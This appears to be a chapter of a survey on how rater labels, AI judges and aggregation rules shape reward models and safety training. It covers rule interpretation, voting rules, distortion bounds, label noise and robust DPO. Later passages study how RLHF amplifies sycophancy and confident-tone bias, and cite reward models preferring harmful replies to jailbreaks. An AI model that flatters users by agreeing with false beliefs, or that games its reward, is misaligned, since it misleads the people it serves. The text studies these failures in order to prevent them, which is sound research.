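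Even a thorough set of rules leaves some cases open. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked with 12 clinicians on criteria for how chatbots should talk to teenagers about mental health. They needed 11 rounds of review, discussion and practice scoring to arrive at 22 criteria. One difficulty is that advising a teenager to tell a trusted adult can be unsafe when the adult at home is the source of the danger, so the criteria have to allow for adults who are unsafe or unavailable. Other unusual family situations may need further exceptions.

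Deciding which rule applies can be difficult too. In OpenAI's project, human and automated labels both recorded whether the model should answer a request or refuse it. The human labels matched only 85% of the automated labels that marked a request as fine to answer. Courts and government agencies exist partly to settle such questions about laws. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI training has no equivalent, and proposes giving AI models explicit principles of interpretation and revising rules that readers interpret differently.

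### One rule among fifty-seven

AI judges can also interpret a rule differently depending on which other rules they are given with it. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six AI judges 500 exchanges between users and AI models. The rules were a simplified version of the 57 in OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. Each judge checked an exchange against one rule at a time and, separately, against the whole list.

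The judges were more lenient when given the whole list of rules. Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules showed a statistically significant change, almost always towards fewer violations. In one exchange, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the AI model said that it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled this a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found no violations when given all 57 rules.

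Liao and colleagues call a judge inconsistent if its verdict on the whole list differs from the strictest of its separate verdicts:

$$Y_{\text{list}} \neq \max_i Y_i$$

Here 1 means a violation, 0 means no violation and ½ means unsure. The share of exchanges with inconsistency rose from 10–30% under two rules to 40–80% under all 57.

Some of that rise comes from false alarms adding up across rules. A judge that wrongly reports a violation of each rule 1% of the time, independently, will report at least one in 44% of good exchanges if it checks 57 rules separately. In those cases, the lenient verdict on the whole list would be correct. But the surrounding rules also changed how judges read each rule, making them more lenient on individual rules, which false alarms adding up cannot explain. The judges did combine their own findings consistently, since their overall verdicts almost always matched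 the rule-by-rule verdicts they gave in the same answer.

That is not necessarily a mistake. Lawyers also read a clause in light of the whole statute, and many of the largest changes were in rules of style, such as "be creative", which may reasonably give way to other concerns. The study has no correct answers to check the verdicts against, but some of the lenient verdicts are indefensible. In an example that Liao and colleagues published with the paper, a user asked whether their family would be better off if the user died, and the AI model said yes. One judge marked this answer as a violation of the rule against encouraging self-harm when given that rule alone, but not when given the whole list.

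Making the judges go through every rule before reaching a verdict reduced inconsistency for three of them and increased it for two. Having an automated system add explicit priorities and exceptions to the rules worked better, removing the inconsistency in about a fifth of new exchanges and introducing it in 4%. Those priorities are policy decisions, and the researchers say people should check them.

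Training one judge to match its verdicts on the whole list to its separate verdicts cut its inconsistency from 71% to 38%. Liao and colleagues point out that training it in the opposite direction, towards the more lenient readings, would have been an equally valid way to make it consistent. The developer has to choose between a stricter judge and a more lenient one, and needs some evidence about actual harm to choose well.

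## What majority votes and averages leave out

Even if every rater is careful and sincere, understands the question and has a settled view, combining their answers loses information, and what is lost depends on how the developer combines them.

### How much each person has at stake

Suppose a hundred people who sometimes feel the urge to hurt themselves compare the two replies from the earlier example. Reply A suggests holding ice cubes, and reply B encourages contact with a crisis line or a friend. Each person rates how well each reply would keep them safe, from 0 (no use at all) to 1. Sixty of them are upset but in no immediate danger, and they find A slightly more useful. The other forty are thinking about suicide, and B is exactly what they need, while A does nothing for them.

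| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Value to each of the 60 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Value to each of the 40 | 0 | 1 |
| Votes | 60 | 40 |
| Average value | 0.33 | 0.67 |

A wins the vote, but B has twice the average value. This happens without anyone making a mistake, because a choice between two replies gives a preference of 0.1 the same weight as a preference of 1.

Keeping the percentages instead of the majority label does not fix this. The developer would see the same 60–40 split if the sixty desperately needed A and the forty barely preferred B. A reward model fitted to all hundred labels would score A about 0.4 points above B in either case.

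Asking for scores and averaging them would pick B. But the average is meaningful only if one person's 0.45 is comparable to another's. Raters who use the ends of the scale also get more influence than those who stay near the middle, so raters who realise this have a reason to exaggerate.

Averages also leave out how widely scores vary. On a 0 to 100 harm scale, a reply that does 10 points of harm to every user has the same average as one that does 100 points of harm to one user in ten and none to the others. A safety team would probably want to be able to tell the two apart.

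### When a minority of votes should be enough

A majority vote also treats a missed harm and a false alarm as equally bad. Suppose that missing a harm is nine times as bad. If $p$ is the chance that an item is harmful, leaving it alone has an expected cost of $9p$ and flagging it has an expected cost of $1-p$. Flagging is the better choice whenever

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}} = \frac{1}{1+9} = 10\%$$

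An item with a 30% chance of being harmful has an expected loss of 2.7 if the developer leaves it alone and 0.7 if the developer flags it. A rule that flags only items with more than a 50% chance of being harmful would leave it alone.

It is tempting to conclude that an item needs flagging once 10% of raters call it unsafe. But the share of votes is not the chance of harm. That chance also depends on how common harmful items are and on what kinds of mistakes raters make. The table applies Bayes' rule to five raters whose errors are independent, in three situations:

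| Votes for "unsafe" | Raters 70% accurate, half of items unsafe | Raters 70% accurate, 5% of items unsafe | Raters catch 30% of harms and wrongly flag 2% of safe items, 5% of items unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 1% | under 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 of 5 | 7% | 0.4% | 17% |
| 2 of 5 | 30% | 2% | 81% |
| 3 of 5 | 70% | 11% | 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 93% | 40% | over 99% |
| 5 of 5 | 99% | 78% | over 99% |

With the same 10% threshold, the developer should flag an item after two votes in the left-hand column, three in the middle and only one in the right-hand column. The right-hand column resembles a subtle harm that most people miss but few report when it is absent. A majority label would discard most of the useful warnings in such data.

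Somebody has to choose the nine-to-one ratio, because the votes don't determine it, and it should differ between harms. Wrongly allowing a rude joke may be no worse than wrongly refusing one, but wrongly allowing instructions for making a pathogen is much worse than wrongly refusing them. If missing a harm were 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be 0.1%. Five votes for "safe" from raters who overlook most harms would still leave a 1% chance of harm, so those raters could never clear an item on their own at that threshold.

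### The voting rule inside a reward model

Developers who collect one label per comparison don't take a vote on each one. Instead, the reward model combines the labels in a way that amounts to a voting rule.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model does not receive as input, such as the rater's identity, the rater's mood, or which of two sets of instructions the rater was following. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to data with hidden context ranks replies by their Borda count, which is how often people choose a reply, on average, over the other replies.

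The reason is fairly simple, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Training adjusts each reply's score until the model's predicted win rate for that reply matches the actual one:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y \succ z)\big]}_{\text{Borda count of } y} = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]$$

Here $z$ is a reply drawn at random from those used for comparisons, and $P(y \succ z)$ is the share of people who choose $y$ over $z$. The right-hand side increases with the score $r(y)$, so the reply with the higher Borda count must have the higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give every reply any score. In real reward models, training on one prompt also changes the scores on others, so the rule holds only approximately.

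The phrase "those used for comparisons" matters a great deal. The example could include a third reply, C, which is a bare refusal. The sixty would rank the replies A, B, C. The forty would rank them B, C, A, because they think a refusal at least doesn't suggest that ice cubes are enough. If everyone follows their own ranking 95% of the time, people would choose A over B 59% of the time, A over C 59%, and B over C 95%.

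If the developer shows all three pairs equally often, A wins 59% of its comparisons and B wins 68%. The fitted model scores B about 0.27 points above A and predicts that people will choose A over B 43% of the time, although they do so 59% of the time. If the developer never shows the refusal, A scores higher. When the two replies in each comparison are independent random draws, A scores higher until refusals make up a fifth of the replies, and B scores higher beyond that.

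So the winner between A and B depends on how often the developer includes a reply that hardly anyone wants. That frequency usually depends on what the language model that wrote the replies tends to produce. If it tends to produce ten slightly different refusals, all ten count. Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity to near-duplicates a particular problem for language models, which can express one answer in many ways. They also warn that later training can magnify small gaps between scores. With a weight of 0.1 on the penalty for drifting from the starting model, a gap of 0.27 multiplies B's probability relative to A's by about 15.

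The result also depends on whether the developer takes the majority label for each pair before fitting the reward model. Doing so produces a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many others they beat. A beats both B and C, so A wins however often refusals appear. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent projects take majority labels first. Two teams with the same raters and replies could therefore train their models towards different answers without noticing that they had chosen different voting rules.

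A reasonable defence of Borda is that it favours replies most people find acceptable over replies that a narrow majority loves and everybody else dislikes. B is the first choice of the forty and the second choice of the sixty, so it is a good compromise. The usual criticism is that this rewards blandness too. Borda also gives raters a reason to lie. If the sixty pretended to prefer the refusal to B, B's win rate would fall sharply and A would win, even with all three pairs equally common.

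### Whether comparisons can reveal the average

In the example, B has the highest average value no matter how many refusals the developer shows. The reward model correctly ranks B highest when refusals are common, but for a reason unrelated to how much the forty need B.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the reward model ranks replies by their average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every reply. Ordinary mood swings might meet this condition, but it fails when a minority has a great deal at stake on one particular reply. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but deprives poorer students of information they may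 need to afford college.

They also prove that no method can always recover the average ranking from such comparisons, even with unlimited data, because different sets of values can produce identical choices. They are wary of the opposite error too, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Anthropic's 2022 dataset contains hidden context that matters for safety. Some labels record which reply was more helpful and others record which was less harmful, but a reward model trained on all the labels receives no information about which criterion each label reflects. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained three reward models on this data and tested them on pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer.

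| Labels used for training | How often the model preferred the harmful reply | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52% | 73% |
| Harmlessness only | 4% | 50% |
| Both | 25% | 68% |

The combined model learned most of what the raters knew about helpfulness but scored the harmful reply higher in a quarter of cases. Any single score has to trade the two goals against each other, so the result doesn't show that the Borda count in particular is at fault. It does show that pooling answers to different questions can lead a model to favour harmful replies even if every label is correct. As a remedy, the researchers propose a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each reply.

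### Distortion

How much average value can a developer lose by learning from comparisons? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this with a ratio they call distortion, borrowed from the theory of voting:

$$\text{distortion} = \max_{\text{populations}}\ \frac{\text{highest average value that any choice of replies could achieve}}{\text{average value that the method achieves}}$$

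A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always finds the best answer. A distortion of 2 means that, for some population, users get half the value they could have had. This loss remains even with unlimited comparisons.

The calculation assumes that each person $i$ assigns every reply a value $u_i$ between 0 and 1, and picks $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u_i(x)-u_i(y)))$. This is the Bradley-Terry model applied to each person separately. A higher $\beta$ means people more reliably pick the reply they value more. At $\beta = 4.6$, someone who values one reply at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99% of the time.

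Their central result is a limit. If each user contributes a single comparison, then no method of any kind can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible replies. At $\beta = 4.6$ the limit is about 2.34.

A population that nearly reaches it is easy to construct. Suppose that 19% of people value one special reply at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 81% value the special reply at 0 and all others at 0.1. The minority almost always picks the special reply. The majority picks against it only 61% of the time, because the difference matters little to them. These effects cancel, so every pair of replies comes out at 50–50. The special reply has an average value of 0.19 and the others have 0.08, but the data don't distinguish it from the others. With a hundred replies to choose from, a method would pick it about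 one time in a hundred.

Nash learning from human feedback replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two replies and predicts how often a randomly chosen rater would prefer one to the other. Training then looks for a policy, meaning a rule for how often to give each reply, that no rival policy can beat more than half the time. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes this more loosely as a policy that "wins on average against any opponent". If one reply beats every other, the policy always gives that reply, but if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, it mixes the three.

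Ordinary RLHF does worse, at least in the worst case. Gölz and colleagues first consider it without the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point:

| How often a person picks a reply worth 1 over a reply worth 0 | $\beta$ | Limit for any method, reached by Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 88% | 2 | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
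| 99.995% | 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

RLHF's true figure lies between the last two columns. With the penalty, its distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$, and may have no upper bound if the developer does not draw the two replies in a pair independently. The same results hold for DPO. Nash learning keeps its guarantee in all these settings.

The guarantees get worse as people become more decisive, because their hesitation carries information about how strongly they prefer one reply. In the example of the hundred people and two replies, at $\beta = 4.6$, the sixty choose A only 61% of the time because it is barely better for them, while the forty choose B 99% of the time. B then receives 63% of all choices, so the vote gives the right answer. A wins only once $\beta$ exceeds about 16, which would require people to choose the better reply about 83% of the time when the difference is only 0.1.

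This depends on people hesitating *because* they have little at stake. Raters also hesitate when they can't follow a technical reply, and they sometimes click the wrong button. Neither depends on how much harm is involved, so hesitation is a less reliable guide to intensity in practice than in the model.

### What the worst cases say about real data

A worst-case bound describes the least favourable population the mathematics allows. It shows that a method cannot offer a better guarantee, but the method may perform much better on typical data.

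Some of the bad cases are very contrived. The exponential result for RLHF uses two replies whose scores depend almost entirely on comparisons with a third. At $\beta = 10$, RLHF can favour a reply valued by only one person in 5,000 over a reply with 500 times its average value. This requires the third reply to appear in the comparisons roughly 20,000 times as often as either of the others, and the starting model to almost never produce it. A milder mismatch between the comparisons and the starting model seems quite plausible, for example when a developer reuses comparisons collected from an older model.

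The worst-case ranking of methods also doesn't hold for every dataset. In the example with a refusal, A beats both other replies, so Nash learning would always give A, which has an average value of 0.33. RLHF would give B, which has an average value of 0.67, if refusals were common enough.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) measures distortion on actual ratings from a public tasting in which 3,369 people scored four coffees. Each person's scores served as their values, and each person in the training data supplied one simulated comparison. The researchers trained several methods on these comparisons. They then calculated how much value each of six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and expertise, received compared with the best single mixture of coffees for that group.

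For the worst-served group, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28, so that group got about 78% of the value it could have had. Distortion was 1.12 when coffees were served at random, and 1.08 with a new method that can serve different coffees to different groups. These figures are for perfectly decisive tasters, for whom the theory provides no guarantee. At $\beta = 4$, Nash learning's distortion was 1.27.

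The small losses are reassuring for coffee, but they are partly due to the setup, which required every method to stay fairly close to serving coffees at random. More importantly, the wrong coffee hurts hardly anybody. Safety questions often involve a small group with a great deal at stake and a large group with very little, like the population in the proof. It would be useful to repeat the measurement with harm ratings from people with different exposure to the harm.

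The limit applies when each user provides only one comparison. Raters usually provide many, and about 20 people produced most of Anthropic's 2022 data. A developer who knows which labels came from the same person might be able to identify the 19% who reliably choose the special reply. But RLHF and Nash learning, as Gölz and colleagues define them, pool all comparisons without using this information, so the limit still applies to them however many comparisons each person makes. To avoid it, a developer needs both a record of who gave each label and a method that uses that record.

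### Training with and without disagreement

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how keeping raters' disagreements in the training data affects a model. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate replies to prompts about gender, such as a question about why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". A model with no safety filter wrote the replies, and was sometimes told to answer as an empathetic person or as a believer in patriarchy.

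Each participant rated five replies for toxicity and four other qualities, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The 1,761 replies received about three ratings each. Raters differed by at least one step in 85% of cases.

The researchers turned the toxicity ratings into five training sets, used DPO to train seven small uncensored models on each, and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the models' outputs from 0 to 1. The table gives the average change in score from before DPO.

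| How the training set treats several ratings of one reply | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Take the average, rounded to the nearest step | −0.229 |
| Take the most common rating, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| Take one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only replies on which all raters agree | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters carries information about safety that majority voting suppresses.

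The results don't establish that, because the training sets differ in size. Keeping every rating gives the model up to 5,475 judgements, compared with 1,761 under majority voting. Requiring full agreement leaves only about 15% of the replies, or around 260, and the small size of that set could alone explain the poor result in the last row. A fairer comparison would repeat each majority label as many times as the reply had raters, so that both sets were the same size.

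The good performance of averaging also raises doubts about the conclusion. An average erases disagreement just as a majority label does, since a reply rated 1, 3 and 5 becomes an ordinary 3. Yet averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating. Both methods use every rater's answer, which majority voting often cannot do with three raters and five options. If all three give different ratings, the "majority" label is a random pick, and with two raters every disagreement is a tie. That would explain why majority voting did little better than asking one person. The experiment is decent evidence for the narrower claim that majority voting works poorly when very few raters use a fine scale.

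A single AI model scored the replies for toxicity, although the study's premise is that people differ about what counts as toxic. The researchers compared the model's scores with the judgements of two human experts on 50 replies and found 85% agreement. The comparison of training sets also measured only toxicity, so a model that had learned to give empty or evasive answers would have scored well.

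The way the researchers combined ratings affected the models' toxicity scores more than the raters' gender did. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, while models trained on every rating and models trained on majority votes differed by 0.084.

### Keeping disagreement and settling on a policy

In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank argue that genuine differences between raters are a record of the values people hold. They think this record is worth preserving as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German), whether or not it improves a model's performance. They cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples, with plain error accounting for less than a quarter of those disagreements. They want developers to publish each rater's labels, recruit raters as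 carefully as survey researchers recruit respondents, and collect scores as well as comparisons.

Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant, in *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, found that safety labels contradicted one another and that existing methods of combining them did not remove the contradictions. They also found that combining the labels erased differences between people with particular combinations of traits. A developer may see how women vote and how older people vote, and still miss the views of older women.

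A model has to respond to a request even when raters disagree about it. If 30% of raters would allow a request for instructions to make a nerve agent, a model that reflected this split would comply 30% of the time. Anyone who asked five times would have an 83% chance of getting the instructions, even though 70% of raters wanted a refusal.

Giving different groups different answers, as in the coffee experiment, works when the consequences fall on the person asking. For example, a model can give blunt advice to people who want it and gentle advice to people who prefer that. This approach doesn't work when the harm falls on somebody else, because the victims of a nerve agent have no say in which group the user belongs to. For grave harms to other people, there has to be one policy for all groups, and the developer has to be accountable for it.

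Xu and colleagues accept that some situations require a single decision. They point to courts, which issue one binding ruling by majority vote but record the dissenting opinions for later use. A developer could likewise enforce one rule and keep all the labels that produced it. Collecting the votes is the expensive part, and a developer who takes a majority vote has already paid for it. Storing five votes costs hardly more than storing one label.

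Dissenting votes are especially useful for grave harms, because a developer who wants to flag items with even a 10% or 1% chance of harm needs to know when one rater in five objected. But if the model refused every item that drew a single objection, the raters' false alarms would add up, and it would refuse too many harmless items. A specialist could review the disputed items instead, but would need a standard for deciding which objections to uphold.

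## How label errors and disagreement enter reward models

Accidental clicks, shared misconceptions and genuine disagreements all enter a reward model's training data as the same kind of label, but they affect its scores differently. Enough correct labels can outweigh the accidental clicks. The model learns a shared misconception as if it were part of what people want, and its score for a response can look confident even when people disagree about that response.

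### Random flips

Suppose that 90% of raters would choose reply B, which encourages contact with a crisis line or a friend, over reply A, which suggests ice cubes. Each label then has a chance $\varepsilon$ of coming out reversed, for example because somebody clicked the wrong button. The developer sees a vote for B if a rater meant B and the label survived, or if a rater meant A and the label flipped:

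$$p_{\text{observed}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_{\text{observed}} - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\big(p-\tfrac12\big)$$

If 20% of the labels flip, a true 90% preference for B shows up as 0.72 + 0.02 = 74%. The factor $1-2\varepsilon$ stays positive as long as fewer than half of the labels flip, so most labels still favor B. At exactly 50% the labels contain no information, and above 50% the ranking reverses.

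However, the gap between the scores shrinks, because it equals the logarithm of the odds:

| True preference for B | Score gap without flips | Observed preference with 20% flips | Score gap with 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 |

Flipped labels shrink the reward gap most when raters' preferences are most one-sided. If 20% of labels are flipped, no observed preference can exceed 80%, which limits the reward gap between two replies to 1.39. A reply that 99% of raters would reject as dangerous is then scored only slightly further below the preferred reply than one that 90% would reject.

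If every pair has the same flip rate and data is unlimited, the ranking of three or more replies also stays the same, because each reply's Borda count moves towards one half by the same factor. However, smaller reward gaps weaken the reinforcement learning that follows. Halving every gap has the same effect as doubling the penalty for drifting from the starting model. A developer can compensate by lowering the penalty, but this does not restore the distinction between a 90% preference and a 99% one.

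Flips also make each label less informative. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) analyses a simplified language model and finds that, when a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped, a developer needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels to reach the same quality. That is 2.8 times as many at 20% flips, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

### Correcting for flips

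The same researchers propose a version of DPO that undoes the flips on average. If $\mathcal{L}(y^+ \succ y^-)$ is the ordinary loss for a label that prefers $y^+$, robust DPO uses

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y^+ \succ y^-) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y^- \succ y^+)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the corrected loss is 1.33 times the loss for the observed label minus 0.33 times the loss for the opposite label. If the rater meant B, the developer sees B with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and A with probability $\varepsilon$. When the corrected loss is averaged over both cases, the terms for A cancel and the terms for B add up to the ordinary loss for B. In the example, the observed 74% becomes (0.8 × 0.74 − 0.2 × 0.26) / 0.6, which is the original 90%. The correction also works for separate reward models.

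An older remedy, label smoothing, adds the two losses instead of subtracting one from the other. It treats every label as only 80% certain, which keeps a model from becoming too confident about individual pairs. But flipped labels have already shrunk the gap, and smoothing shrinks it further, from 1.05 to 0.59, as the observed 74% becomes 64%.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the correction on a language model trained to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences, and the researchers reversed 40% of them. After 1,000 training steps, robust DPO's reviews scored 0.99 on average, as high as those from DPO with clean labels. Plain DPO reached 0.88 and smoothing 0.83. With a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, the correction raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94.

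In that test the researchers knew the flip rate because they had set it. A developer with real labels has to estimate it. If the true rate is 20% and the developer assumes 25%, the corrected preference for B is 98% and the score gap is 3.9 instead of 2.2. Assuming 30% gives an impossible preference of 110%, and training on that pair would push the two scores apart without limit.

A developer can't infer the flip rate from an observed preference of 74% alone. It could come from a 90% preference with 20% of labels flipped, an 80% preference with 10% flipped, or a 74% preference with none flipped. In the last case, correcting for 20% flips would shrink a real minority from 26% to 10%. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest trying several flip rates on held-out data, which works best if the developer trusts the held-out labels. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) avoids relying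 on one flip rate by treating the preference rates as uncertain and guarding against unfavourable values.

### Experiments with artificial noise

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how much reversed preference labels harm performance at different rates. They used a large reward model to choose between pairs of replies from a smaller language model, and treated its choices as correct. They then reversed between 5% and 50% of those choices and trained the smaller model on the resulting labels with DPO. To evaluate the training, they measured how often the same reward model scored the trained model's replies above those of the original model. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful answers in conversations from Anthropic's 2022 dataset.

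Below 30% label noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowers the trained model's win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowers it by 20 to 30 points. This matters if 20% to 40% of the preference labels in use are wrong, as Gao and colleagues report. The steeper decline at high noise is consistent with Chowdhury and colleagues' formula. Under that formula, raising the share of flipped labels from 10% to 20% increases the number of labels needed from 1.6 to 2.8 times the number needed without noise, while raising it from 35% to 45% increases it from 11 to 100 times. At 45% noise, the trained model still beat the model it started from more than half the time, but at 50%, training made it worse.

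Gao and colleagues also tried noise that falls mainly on close pairs, and noise in the scores behind the choices. All the types did similar harm at equal rates. This result may not hold for other kinds of error, because in every version the better reply still wins more often than not and the errors don't favour any particular tone or length.

Graded labels can be more robust. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on HelpSteer2, a public dataset of helpfulness ratings, with labels from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). Their method learns the cut-offs between grades, such as how large a score gap raters call "slightly better". They then corrupted the labels and tested the models on RewardBench, a set of reply pairs with a known better reply.

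Replacing 25% of the labels with random grades did no harm, and the models still learned something useful when 50% were random. Shifting every label by one grade left average accuracy at 81% to 85%, compared with 84% for clean labels.

These noise levels are milder than they sound. Replacing half of the labels with random grades reverses only about 21% of the preferences, because a random grade favours the wrong reply three times in seven. Shifting a label by one grade reverses none, because "slightly better" can only become "better" or a tie. The experiment is also weak evidence about errors in safety labels, because HelpSteer2 records helpfulness. Corrupting labels about harm would be a better way to test the effect of those errors.

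*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped labels in Anthropic's 2022 data, which covers both helpfulness and harmlessness. The average score gap between preferred and rejected replies halved when 16% of labels were swapped for a small reward model and 33% for a larger one. The flip formula predicts that the gap will halve at 19% when the true preference is 90%, and at 25% when it is nearly even. The models' accuracy at picking the preferred reply did not track this loss, so a team that monitors only accuracy could miss heavy label corruption.

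With 50% of the labels swapped, the labels contain no information, but longer replies still tended to score higher. The correlation between length and score was 0.39, up from 0.16 with clean labels. A reward model that can learn nothing from its labels apparently relies on surface features instead, so random label noise can produce a systematic bias.

### Flips that depend on the reply

These experiments all added artificial noise, which is spread more evenly than real errors. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that raters typically disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts.

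Flip rates that differ between comparisons can change the ranking of replies, even when every rate is below 50%. Suppose careful raters would choose reply X over a bare refusal 90% of the time, and reply Y over the same refusal 75% of the time. X is technical and hard to follow, so 30% of its labels flip. Y is in plain language, so only 5% flip. The observed preferences are 66% for X and 72.5% for Y, so Y gets the higher score although X is better. If the flip rate on a pair exceeds 50%, as it would for a subtle harm that 70% of raters miss, the observed preference reverses.

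Methods built for random noise can also backfire when errors have a pattern. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) reversed labels in Anthropic's data either at random or so that shorter replies won. With 20% of labels reversed to favor shorter replies, Dr. DPO, which is designed for noisy labels, did worse than plain DPO. A likely reason is that the remaining correct labels become the outliers once a model has learned the bias.

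Cho and colleagues' method, GAPO, held up better. For each batch of training pairs, it finds the small change to the model that would most reduce the average gap between preferred and rejected replies. It then gives less weight to pairs whose gap shrinks sharply under that change. In their tests, these pairs included a disproportionate share of the corrupted ones, but the researchers warn that the weight does not measure data quality, because the gap may also shrink sharply for a hard pair that is correctly labelled.

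The length rule is still artificial and much simpler than the mistakes people make. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) addresses the same concern for models trained on tasks with checkable answers. It includes a separate study of real annotation errors because real noise is often "systematic and ambiguous", but those errors are in reference answers, not in preferences between replies.

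### A mistake that most raters share

Suppose raters judge replies by their safety but also like a confident tone, without noticing that it sways them. Let $s(y)$ be how safe they would find reply $y$ if tone played no part. Let $c(y)$ be 1 for a confident reply and 0 for any other, and let $b$ be the strength of the liking. Then

$$P(y \succ z) = \sigma\big(s(y) - s(z) + b\,[c(y) - c(z)]\big)$$

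A Bradley-Terry reward model looks for scores whose differences reproduce these choices, and the following scores do so exactly:

$$r(y) = s(y) + b\,c(y) + \text{constant}$$

The reward now includes the bonus for confidence. The number of labels does not appear in the equation, so collecting more labels makes the estimate more precise but cannot remove the bonus.

For example, suppose a cautious, safe reply has $s = 1$, a confident, dangerous one has $s = 0$, and $b = 1.5$. The dangerous reply then scores 0.5 higher, and raters choose it 62% of the time. With 100 labels, the developer would estimate its lead as 0.5, give or take 0.2. With 10,000 labels, the margin of error falls to 0.02, and the developer can be almost certain that raters prefer the dangerous reply. Robust DPO with an assumed random flip rate of 20% would make matters worse by raising the estimated preference for the dangerous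 reply from 62% to 70%.

Reinforcement learning then favours whatever earns the bonus. For a fixed reward and a penalty of weight $\beta$, the best possible policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

so the bonus multiplies the odds of a confident reply by $e^{b/\beta}$. If $\beta = 0.3$, that is about 148. A starting model that sounded confident in 20% of its replies would do so in 97% after training, even if confident replies were no safer than others. The raters' liking was weaker than that, since they would have chosen a confident reply over an equally safe cautious one only 82% of the time.

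Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens with sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. Let $g$ be 1 for a reply that agrees and 0 for one that doesn't. The change in the share of agreeing replies is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{after}}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}[g] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{start}}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

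Agreement therefore increases exactly when, among the replies the starting model already writes, those that agree have a higher average value of $e^{r/\beta}$ than those that don't. If the starting model never agrees with a false belief, there is no agreement to increase.

Because of the exponential, a few replies with very high scores can outweigh all the others. Suppose half of a model's replies to a false claim correct it and score 1. The other half agree with the claim and score 0, except that one in a hundred of these is charming and scores 4. Corrections still score much higher on average. With $\beta = 1$, training reduces agreement from 50% to 36%. With $\beta = 0.5$, the charming replies outweigh the corrections and agreement rises to 81%. A developer who tests a reward model with cautious training (high $\beta$) could conclude that it discourages sycophancy, then get the opposite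 result from stronger training (low $\beta$).

The same problem arises without further training if a developer generates many replies and returns the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common across the models and datasets they tested, including some where they had injected a bias. As a remedy, they subtract a penalty for agreement just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. To use this method, a developer must already know about the bias and be able to detect it in a reply.

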